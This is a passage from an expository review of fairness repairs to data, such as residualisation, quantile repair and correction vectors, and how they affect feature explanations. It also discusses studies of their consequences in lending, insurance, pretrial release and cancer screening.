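The equality of weights doesn't extend to decision trees, and residualisation can drastically change their explanations. In *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019) used phone recordings of movement to identify people with Parkinson's disease. Their data covered 796 patients and 3,148 others, with 50 features extracted from the recordings by a neural network. Age affects both movement and the risk of the disease, so they regressed every feature on age, kept the residuals and trained random forests on 30 random splits of the data.

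The four features that were least important in the original forests became the four most important. They were also the residualised features with the strongest non-linear relation to age. The forests were slightly more accurate than on the original data, and their predictions still depended on age. A doctor who read the new ranking as a list of the best signs of Parkinson's would have been looking mostly at indirect measures of age.

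The feature with the strongest relation to age was a yes/no column. Residualisation can make such a column reveal age, much as the residualised Medicare column revealed a person's group. Suppose 3 per cent of 40-year-olds, 5 per cent of 60-year-olds and 7 per cent of 80-year-olds have a "yes". Residualisation subtracts these expected shares, so a "no" becomes −0.03, −0.05 or −0.07 at those ages. The column now records age exactly for the roughly 95 per cent of people with a "no", so a column that was nearly useless before can become the most informative one in the table.

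Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) show in *Confound-leakage* that residualisation can change which features a model relies on even when the residualised features correlate very highly with the originals. They used a decision tree at most two levels deep to predict whether a bank's customers would open a term deposit. After residualisation, the features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals, about the same as He and colleagues reported. Nevertheless, the new tree relied on different features from the old one, and its AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98.

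Hamdan and colleagues chose the strongest possible case for this test by removing the outcome itself, which a bank would not know when a new customer arrived. To check where the improvement came from, they shuffled every feature so that none could predict the outcome. The AUC was 0.48 without residualisation and 0.99 with it, so the adjustment must have added information about the removed variable to the features. They then simulated variables with weaker correlations with the outcome, from 0.2 to 0.8, and found signs of leakage in five of ten datasets.

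*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a milder case. Regressing sex, age and education out of the features slightly improved the predictions, although the researchers had expected it to make them worse. They infer that the removed information had leaked back in. Kenfack and colleagues found that newer models can identify almost everyone's sex from residualised columns. Together, these results suggest that if accuracy rises after residualisation, an analyst should test for leakage before trusting any ranking of the features.

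Explanations can also make the opposite error and assign importance to an attribute that the data no longer reveal. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tests this on diabetes medical records with eight features, including age. A linear method called FairPCA compressed the features into seven new ones designed to remove information about age, and a logistic regression predicted diabetes from those. The paper's own method, ROT, showed age as unimportant, but SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model around a single prediction) did not.

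This is probably because SHAP and LIME change a person's age while holding the other entries fixed. The compression uses the age column to cancel out what the other columns reveal about age, so changing that column alone upsets the cancellation and moves the prediction. The contribution of −4 for the first group in the table above has the same cause. An attribute can therefore influence the calculation because it is used to remove the result's statistical dependence on that attribute.

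### Rankings under fairness constraints

*The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Anderson and Visweswaran, 2025) compared SHAP rankings before and after a fairness intervention on three datasets. The first has seven yes/no features for predicting urinary tract infection in feverish children aged two or under. The second is COMPAS, with nine features. The third has 210 features for predicting major bleeding within a year in 24,468 patients on blood thinners for an irregular heartbeat.

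They trained four kinds of model on each dataset, first normally and then with a constraint that pushed the true positive and false positive rates for Black and non-Black people closer together. For each kind of model, they ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value before and after adding the constraint, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the order is unchanged, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed.

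| Model | Urinary infection | COMPAS | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The constraint reduced the differences between the groups' error rates. On the infection data, for example, the largest difference fell from 0.29–0.54, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.16. The rankings sometimes changed more for one group than for the other. For the random forest on COMPAS, the correlation was 0.72 among Black defendants and 0.87 among other defendants. Anderson and Visweswaran conclude that fairness constraints can substantially alter explanations, especially those of complex models.

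That conclusion is plausible, but the study cannot show how removing dependence from data affects explanations, because it changed the training procedure and left the features unchanged. The high figures for logistic regression resemble the result that He and colleagues proved for linear regression, but they come from a different intervention.

The statistical test is another weakness. Its null hypothesis was that the two rankings are unrelated, and Anderson and Visweswaran took failure to reject it as evidence that the rankings differ. With few features, the correlation between even similar rankings may not be significant. They therefore marked a correlation of 0.89 on the infection data as a significant change at the strictest level, but treated a correlation of 0.76 on the bleeding data, which has 210 features, as stable.

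The correlations themselves are more informative, though seven features make them coarse. If d is the number of places by which a feature moves and n is the number of features, then without ties

rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Swapping two adjacent features in a ranking of seven gives a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as for logistic regression on the infection data. Retraining a neural network from a different random starting point can easily cause such a swap. Anderson and Visweswaran did not measure how much the rankings vary when only the starting point changes, so part of the difference between simple and complex models may be noise.

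The lowest figure in the table, 0.61, comes from a network that detected 53 per cent of infections before the fairness constraint and only 1.5 per cent afterwards. A model that almost never predicts an infection makes nearly the same predictions for all groups, but its ranking of the features is not a useful guide to how the constraint affects a working model.

The results on bleeding also need caution because most of the bleeds in the test data must be copies or synthetic records. About 560 patients in the cohort had a major bleed, but the reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that about half of the 15,959 test records, or some 8,000, were bleeds. If versions of the same patient appeared in both the training and the test data, that would help explain why three of the four models scored about 0.99. In that case, the stable rankings may partly reflect patients that the models had memorised.

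*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) also constrained training, but towards statistical parity. Importance generally spread from a few dominant features to more features, and some contributions changed sign. However, when the dominant features were highly predictive, the method could not reduce their influence without an unacceptable loss of performance.

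The studies by Chaibub Neto and colleagues and Hamdan and colleagues isolate the effect of altering the data, but the first used features without everyday meaning, and the tree comparison in the second came from an extreme case. A lender would need a different experiment. The lender could take a table with readable columns, train each model many times on the original data, and record how much the SHAP rankings vary by chance. It could then repeat the training on residualised, quantile-repaired and jointly repaired versions of the same records and see whether the rankings change by more than they did by chance.

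Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first is a harmless change of data format, because *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that ordinary data preparation choices can significantly alter SHAP explanations. The second is a leakage test on every altered dataset. Comparing ranks is safer than comparing raw scores because the size of SHAP values depends on the model, as *An ExplainableFair Framework for Prediction of Substance Use Disorder Treatment Completion* (2024) points out.

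### Records of what changed

Instead of explaining only the final prediction, a system can also report how it altered a person's record. Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors*, apply this idea to neural networks, which normally turn a record into a code that nobody can read. They force the network to output one number for each original feature. This list is the correction vector **w**, and the altered record is

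**z** = **x** + **w**.

Another part of the system predicts the outcome from **z**. An entry of **w**, converted back to everyday units, might mean "add two points to this applicant's test score". In a second design, an invertible network maps every group onto a common distribution, and the correction is the difference between the new record and the old one. In almost all comparisons, requiring readable corrections made no statistically significant difference to fairness.

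Simpler repairs provide correction vectors without extra work. For residualised experience, the correction is −2 years for everyone in the first group and +2 for everyone in the second. For quantile-repaired test scores, the correction depends on rank. For example, it is −125 points for the woman who scored 750 and +125 for the man who scored 500.

The corrections that the neural networks learned were often stranger. These are the group averages of two features before and after correction:

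| Feature | Method | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences (COMPAS) | Invertible network | 1.9 → 0.9 | 2.6 → 0.9 |
| Prior offences (COMPAS) | Adversarial ranker | 1.9 → 1.8 | 2.6 → 2.5 |
| Prior offences (COMPAS) | Variational autoencoder | 1.9 → 2.2 | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Law school admission test | Invertible network | 37.7 → 39.9 | 28.9 → 50.6 |
| Law school admission test | Adversarial ranker | 37.7 → 33.1 | 28.9 → 30.9 |

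The autoencoder doubled the gap in prior offences between the groups, yet its predictions were fair overall. The invertible network gave the disadvantaged group an average admission test score above 48, the highest score possible at the time. On the Adult dataset, the autoencoder changed average capital gains of about $600 in one group and $1,300 in the other to average losses of more than $10,000 in both.

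Cerrato and colleagues observe that the corrections were more intuitive when only one network layer followed them. A deeper network can reinterpret a distorted feature, so the feature doesn't have to look fair. They also say that the two models with a single layer after the correction clearly closed the gaps in every dataset, but in their figures both models left the gap in prior offences almost unchanged.

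Readable corrections are still useful for choosing between models, since a developer can reject a model that adds twenty points to a test score. But the corrections don't show how one network computes them or how another uses the corrected record.

Bian's FairSHAP, described earlier, alters data more selectively, changing only a few entries. Its SHAP values measure how much each entry contributes to the change in the prediction when the person's recorded sex or race is switched, rather than to the prediction itself. The program replaces an entry with the matched person's only if that contribution is at least 0.05. Bian proves that each replacement reduces the change in the prediction by at least 0.05, apart from a remainder caused by interactions between features, which is small when the two people are very similar.

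On German credit, FairSHAP reduced the average movement from 0.079 to 0.024. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen entries with a partner's values reduced it only to 0.064, so SHAP values were evidently a good guide to which entries to replace. On Adult, the two procedures gave almost the same result, 0.027 and 0.028, though FairSHAP narrowed the parity gap more. Bian suggests that turning categories into many columns makes the important entries harder to find.

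FairSHAP alters only the training data. New applicants' records go into the model unchanged, so an explanation of a decision can refer to the income or work history the applicant reported.

### Reasons for the person concerned

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Cerrato and colleagues read this as meaning that an organisation must make the basis of a decision comprehensible but need not disclose the formula. They argue that a correction vector may help satisfy this requirement where an unreadable code would not, but they leave the question to further legal assessment.

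Cerrato and colleagues also see a legal risk in the same openness. A correction vector can show that the program lowered a particular person's test score because of their group, which may conflict with that person's right not to be discriminated against. An unreadable code may penalise the same person without anyone noticing. They wrote when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. The Act has since become law, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review (July 2026) in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

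The method of repair affects how useful a reason is to a refused applicant. Suppose the employer in the worked example requires 7 years of adjusted experience and turns down someone from the first group who has 8 recorded years. The employer could tell the applicant that their adjusted experience was 6 years, which does not appear on the application form. The employer could also say that one more year would have been enough, which is true because residualisation shifts everyone in a group by the same amount and so preserves the distance to the cut-off.

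Quantile repair stretches or compresses each group's scale, so even that distance has to be converted back to original units. In the test-score example, a point on the repaired scale equals 1.33 original points for a woman and 0.67 for a man. If two applicants each fall 15 repaired points short, the woman needs 20 more points on the actual test and the man needs 10, so telling them they missed by 15 would mislead both. Joint repair is even harder to convert because it adjusts all the features together, so a change in an applicant's income can also change the repaired value of their debt.

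## Studies of lending, insurance, criminal justice and medicine

Several researchers have used records of real decisions to measure consequences that an accuracy score does not show, such as how many more people would miss their court hearings or how much money a bank would lose. They mostly took old cases, recalculated the predictions by a different method and worked out what would have followed. None of the studies below tested altered data in a system that was making decisions at the time.

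### Re-arrest in Florida

Johndrow and Lum adjusted the records of defendants in Broward County one feature at a time, in a fixed order: age, adult prior offences, three variables counting juvenile charges, and sex.

1. It estimates how the feature is distributed among people of the defendant's race who have the same values on the features already adjusted.
2. It finds the defendant's rank in that distribution, drawing at random among tied ranks.
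3. It replaces the value with the one at the same rank among all defendants.

If four prior offences put a defendant at the 70th percentile for their race and adjusted age, the new record shows the number of prior offences at the 70th percentile of the whole dataset. The random draws can give the same person a different record each time, so Johndrow and Lum made many adjusted datasets (50 by default) and averaged the predictions.

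The procedure makes each adjusted feature independent of race and of the features adjusted before it. Older defendants have had more time to accumulate offences, but in the adjusted data age and prior offences are unrelated. Despite this severe distortion, the AUC of a random forest fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, while the commercial COMPAS score reached 0.70 on the same defendants. The adjusted values still record how a defendant compares with others of the same race and age, so a model can recover most of the original features' information about differences within a race.

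Individual defendants were affected much more than the AUC suggests. With a cut-off at a 50 per cent risk of re-arrest, the random forest's results changed as follows:

| | African American | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were correct | 67% → 67% | 68% → 68% | 67% → 70% |
| People not re-arrested whom the model flagged | 24% → 18% | 13% → 22% | 12% → 19% |
| Flagged people who were re-arrested | 71% → 75% | 67% → 63% | 66% → 65% |

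Combined with the COMPAS base rates given earlier, these figures imply that the model flagged roughly 39 per cent of African American defendants and 24 per cent of white defendants before the adjustment, and 34 and 36 per cent after it.

Whether the extra flags for white defendants are errors depends on how well re-arrest measures reoffending. Johndrow and Lum consider it an unreliable measure, citing research in which African American drug users were arrested at several times the rate of white users, although the two populations used drugs at about the same rate. They have no way to measure the bias, so they assume that risk is distributed the same way in every race. If they are right, the original model underestimated the risk of white defendants reoffending. If reoffending does differ by race, the adjustment has shifted some of the false alarms onto white defendants. The records are consistent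 with either account, as in cases A and C of the worked example.

### Averaging the attribute out of the prediction

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that leaves the features alone. The analyst first fits a model that includes the sensitive attribute s alongside the other features, written here as a single feature x:

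y = a + bx + cs + error.

To make a prediction, the analyst then gives everybody the average value of the attribute, s̄:

ŷ = a + bx + cs̄.

Two people with the same x get the same prediction, and a new applicant does not have to state their race or sex.

Simply deleting s before fitting would have changed the weight on x to

b + c × Cov(x, s) / Var(x).

The second term, called the proxy effect, is the part of x's weight that arises because x helps predict the attribute. Pope and Sydnor's method removes this term and keeps b. Residualisation also gives the weight b, but applies it to a version of the feature with the difference between the groups removed.

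The loss of signal under each method follows from this. Let Δx be the difference between the groups' averages of x, and π₀ and π₁ their shares of the population.

| Method | Gap between the groups' average predictions | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute included | bΔx + c | 0 |
| Pope and Sydnor | bΔx | π₀π₁c² |
| Residualisation | 0 | π₀π₁(bΔx + c)² |

Pope and Sydnor's method is therefore more accurate than residualisation whenever c, the gap among people with the same x, is smaller in size than the whole gap in outcomes. In case A of the worked example, where b is 2, Δx is 4 years and c is zero, the RMSE stays at 4 with their method but rises to 5.7 with residualisation.

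In case B, where the records of experience are wrong, c is −8. The method preserves the recording error in full, and its RMSE is 5.7, compared with 4 after residualisation and 5.2 if the employer does nothing. The method suits an analyst who accepts the recorded differences in x as legitimate signal and objects only to the use of x as a proxy for group membership.

Pope and Sydnor had in mind models that assign prices or eligibility, and American unemployment offices run many of these. A 1993 federal law requires states to score people who claim unemployment benefit by how likely they are to use up their entitlement, so that offices can refer them to services that help them find work. Coffey Communications' *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models* (2007) evaluated these deployed models for the US Department of Labor, but it did not examine data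 altered for fairness.

New Jersey's regulation, *Statistical modeling process* in the New Jersey Administrative Code, allows only "nondiscriminatory variables", which must include industry or occupation. Because men and women tend to work in different occupations, the weights on occupation can partly capture the effect of sex if the state fits its model without a column for sex. Pope and Sydnor's method is designed to remove this proxy effect while keeping occupation in the model.

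### Pretrial release in New York

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, applied the method to New York City's courts. Judges there decide whether to release defendants before trial, and during the years studied the law let them consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The data cover 264,379 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a Black or white man was released before trial. Black defendants missed a hearing in 16 per cent of their cases, compared with 10 per cent for white defendants.

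Yang and Dobbie chose eleven inputs similar to those of a widely used risk score, including age, past convictions, past failures to appear and the type of charge. All eleven correlated with race, so a rule against correlated inputs would have left the court with nothing to predict from. With so many cases, however, even a very weak correlation is distinguishable from zero, so finding a correlation for every input is little evidence of how much each one reveals about race. The proxy effects were modest. When Yang and Dobbie removed race, the reduction in risk associated with a drink-driving charge rose from 6.4 to 7.2 percentage points, and the reduction associated with being ten years older rose from 2.6 to 2.8.

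They then simulated releasing the half of these men with the lowest predicted risk. The release rates below are calculated from the racial make-up they report for the released group.

| Model | Black defendants released | White defendants released | Released men who miss a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 41.9% | 75.3% | 8.35% |
| Race deleted | 45.8% | 63.1% | 8.38% |
| Pope and Sydnor's method | 46.4% | 61.3% | 8.40% |
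| Fitted to white defendants only | 46.3% | 61.5% | 8.42% |

Deleting the sensitive attribute's column accounted for most of the reduction in the gap, and removing the proxy effects reduced it a little more. A gap of 15 points remained because the method keeps differences in criminal history and other inputs. The changes led to two additional missed hearings for every 10,000 people released.

Yang and Dobbie estimate that, citywide, switching from deleting race to Pope and Sydnor's method would have freed another 3,500 Black defendants over the five years and led to 76 more failures to appear. Both totals seem to be about double what they should be. They match a calculation based on all 379,048 cases with a bail hearing, but the policy releases defendants in only half of those cases. Using that half gives about 1,700 more Black defendants freed and 38 more failures to appear. The ratio of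 additional releases to additional failures to appear is the same either way.

Yang and Dobbie did not try residualisation, but the formula above gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy it would have lost. People of different races with otherwise identical inputs differed by 3.5 points in their risk of missing a hearing, and the overall racial gap was 6 points. The full model explained only 4.5 per cent of the variance in appearances, so it had little accuracy to lose. Pope and Sydnor's method would reduce this figure to about 4.3 per cent and residualisation to about 4.0.

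The last row of the table comes from a variant that learns its weights from white defendants alone and applies them to everybody. Yang and Dobbie suggest it for cases where biased policing has made Black defendants' criminal records a worse guide to their behaviour. The weights changed considerably, with ten more years of age lowering the predicted risk by 1.2 points instead of 2.6. The variant was nearly as accurate as the others when half the men were released, but when 90 per cent were released, 12.9 per cent of them missed a hearing, compared with 12.6 per cent under the other models.

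### Insurance premiums

Insurers have developed a close relative of Pope and Sydnor's method. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) sets out the definition. Let μ(x, d) be the expected cost of a customer with features x and sensitive attribute d. The discrimination-free price is the average of this cost over the attribute,

price(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P\*(d),

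where the weights P\*(d) are usually the groups' shares of all customers. For a linear model this is the same as inserting the average value of the attribute, but the formula works for any model.

*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) compares discrimination-free prices with two alternatives in a simulation where smoking is related to gender. Prices that used gender matched the true expected costs. Prices from a model without gender still discriminated, because smoking status was partly a proxy for gender.

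In a hypothetical example, half of an insurer's customers are women. Non-smoking women cost the insurer an average of €100 a year and non-smoking men €160, and smoking adds €100 for either sex. Smoking rates are 20 per cent among the women and 60 per cent among the men. In the last row, randomised quantile repair has altered the smoking data so that 40 per cent of each sex are recorded as smokers.

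| Pricing method | Non-smoker pays | Smoker pays | Average woman pays | Average man pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex included | €100 (woman), €160 (man) | €200 (woman), €260 (man) | €120 | €220 |
| Sex deleted | €120 | €245 | €145 | €195 |
| Discrimination-free | €130 | €230 | €150 | €190 |
| Smoking column repaired | €147 (if recorded as such) | €205 (if recorded as such) | €170 | €170 |

Deleting sex from the data overcharges smokers, because most smokers are men and the charge for smoking picks up part of the effect of sex. The discrimination-free price adds €100 for smoking, which is what smoking costs the insurer. Repairing the smoking column achieves statistical parity, but only by recording a quarter of the non-smoking women as smokers and a third of the smoking men as non-smokers. The price difference between recorded smokers and non-smokers then shrinks to €58, so customers have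 less reason to give up smoking, and the non-smoking women recorded as smokers can reasonably object to paying the higher price.

All four methods bring in €170 per customer, enough to cover the claims. Discrimination-free prices do not always match claims. If smoking added €200 to a man's costs instead of €100, claims would average €200 per customer but the prices would bring in only €190. The insurer could make up the difference by weighting men's costs at 60 per cent and women's at 40 per cent. The 2022 paper mentions unbiased prices as one reason to depart from the groups' actual shares.

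Joint repair of insurance data is a newer subject. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) adapts an optimal transport method to policies lasting many years, whose cost depends on how likely a customer is to move between states such as healthy, ill and dead at each age. The method repairs the continuous features, combines them with the customer's age when the policy began, and uses the result to estimate the rate of each transition. Categorical features such as occupation are a problem because their values have no natural distance between them.

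Age is the main difficulty. If an insurer's female customers are older than its male ones, prices that rise with age will differ between the sexes even after every other feature is repaired. The insurer has to decide whether men and women should have the same distribution of prices overall or only when compared at the same age. The second option is a form of conditional repair that treats age as a legitimate reason for prices to differ.

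### Profit from loans

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, tested quantile repair and seven other fairness methods on seven sets of loan records. The sensitive attribute was age, split at 25. They measured profit per euro lent, assuming that a borrower who repays earns the lender about 27 cents in interest and that one who defaults costs it about the same on average. They counted refusing someone who would have repaid as a loss of the same 27 cents.

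They report that, on average, quantile repair lowered profit by 10.6 per cent but raised AUC by 0.8 per cent. Their results for the separate datasets suggest a different pattern. The approval gap below is the difference between the age groups' approval rates.

| Dataset | Loans | AUC | Profit per €1,000 lent | Approval gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.812 → 0.812 | €49.2 → €49.4 | 30.8 → 29.9 |
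| Benelux lender | 3,123 | 0.790 → 0.788 | €65.9 → €63.8 | 35.4 → 36.2 |
| Taiwan | 23,531 | 0.753 → 0.791 | €64.3 → €76.9 | 12.1 → 17.8 |
| UK lender | 30,000 | 0.713 → 0.717 | €18.0 → €13.1 | 31.1 → 29.3 |
| PAKDD contest | 50,000 | 0.605 → 0.602 | €13.9 → €13.4 | 43.5 → 41.3 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 0.855 → 0.854 | €40.6 → €41.9 | 24.6 → 19.4 |
| Home Credit | 307,511 | 0.741 → 0.739 | €36.7 → €36.1 | 33.0 → 27.8 |

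The seven percentage changes in profit average only −1.8 per cent, and in euros the average profit rises slightly. The reported 10.6 per cent probably comes from averaging percentages over individual runs, where a run with hardly any profit can produce a very large percentage. Still, the UK lender's profit fell by 27 per cent while AUC on the same loans went up, so a lender that looked only at AUC would have missed the loss.

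On the Taiwanese data, six of the eight fairness methods had a higher AUC than the ordinary model. This suggests that the ordinary model was unusually poor, so the apparent improvement is not good evidence that repair improves records. On the other six datasets, the average change in AUC was close to zero.

Quantile repair also did little for young applicants. The approval gap stayed near 30 points or above in most of the datasets. One reason is that Kozodoi and colleagues selected the most profitable repair strength between 0.5 and 1, rather than the fairest. They also describe repairing only the training data. If they left the test applicants' records unaltered, the model's inputs still included the original proxies.

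Other methods narrowed the gap more but also reduced profit more. Reweighing narrowed it by 66 per cent on average and lowered profit by 23 per cent, while a penalty during training narrowed it by 12 per cent and lowered profit by 4 per cent. With the best method for each dataset, a lender could bring the difference in error rates between the age groups below 20 percentage points for about 5 per cent of its profit, but eliminating it cost more than 35 per cent.

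Kozodoi and colleagues also consider harm to borrowers. If one group defaults more often, statistical parity (equal approval rates) leads to more defaults in that group, and a default can hurt a person more than being refused a loan. They therefore prefer equal error rates to statistical parity.

### Race in a cancer risk model

The medical evidence is about deleting the race column, a cruder intervention that leaves the other features' dependence on race in place. In the colorectal cancer study by Zink and colleagues, described earlier, leaving out race hardly changed AUC but lowered the Black share of the higher-risk half by 8 percentage points. If doctors had offered screening to that half of the 77,836 participants, leaving out race would have meant offering it to roughly 3,100 fewer Black people.

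Removing dependence from the other features as well would probably have made this worse. Black participants had the higher rate of cancer, and residualising every feature in a linear model gives both groups the same average predicted risk. Pope and Sydnor's method would also have discarded any part of the difference that the other features did not explain. The same step releases more Black defendants in New York, where a high score leads to detention. In cancer testing it would deny care to Black patients, because patients need a high score to be tested.

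### Outcomes seen only for selected people

A court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if a judge releases them, and a bank learns whether an applicant will repay only if it lends to them. Yang and Dobbie had outcomes for about 70 per cent of the cases that went to a bail hearing, so their simulated policy of releasing half the defendants releases half of those whom judges had already considered safe enough to release. Among all defendants, a larger share would probably have missed their hearings.

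Selection can also create or hide differences between groups. Imagine two groups of 100 defendants, each with 20 people who would miss a hearing if released. Judges detain 10 people from the first group, including 5 of the 20, and 40 from the second, including 14 of the 20. In the records, 15 of the 90 people released from the first group missed a hearing (17 per cent), compared with 6 of the 60 released from the second (10 per cent). A model trained on these records would treat the second group as safer, although the groups are equally risky and the difference arises because judges were stricter with the second.

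An analyst using a method that alters only the features can estimate residuals or ranks from the complete set of records, because courts and banks hold features for everyone, including the people they detained or refused. But the downstream model still has to learn its weights from people whose outcomes are known, and the analyst can test its accuracy only on those same people.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, found a way to partly make up for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. New York assigns cases to bail judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose that judges who release 70, 80 and 90 per cent of defendants find that 10, 12 and 14 per cent of those released miss a hearing. Extending this trend suggests that 16 per cent would miss one if all defendants were released. The estimate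 is reliable only if the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge's release rate.

Arnold and colleagues show that algorithmic discrimination arises when the inputs differ systematically between people from different groups who would behave the same way if released. They use variation in judges' leniency to estimate these differences, then remove them. In the New York data, this eliminated the measured discrimination and made the predictions more accurate. Unlike residualisation and quantile repair, the procedure allows group differences that reflect how people would behave if released.

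The selection problem remains after a model is deployed, because the model's decisions then determine whose outcomes are observed. A lender can reduce the problem by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Unemployment offices see the outcomes of everyone they score, but the help they provide can change those outcomes. A claimant correctly marked as likely to run out of benefits may find a job because of that help, which makes the prediction look wrong.
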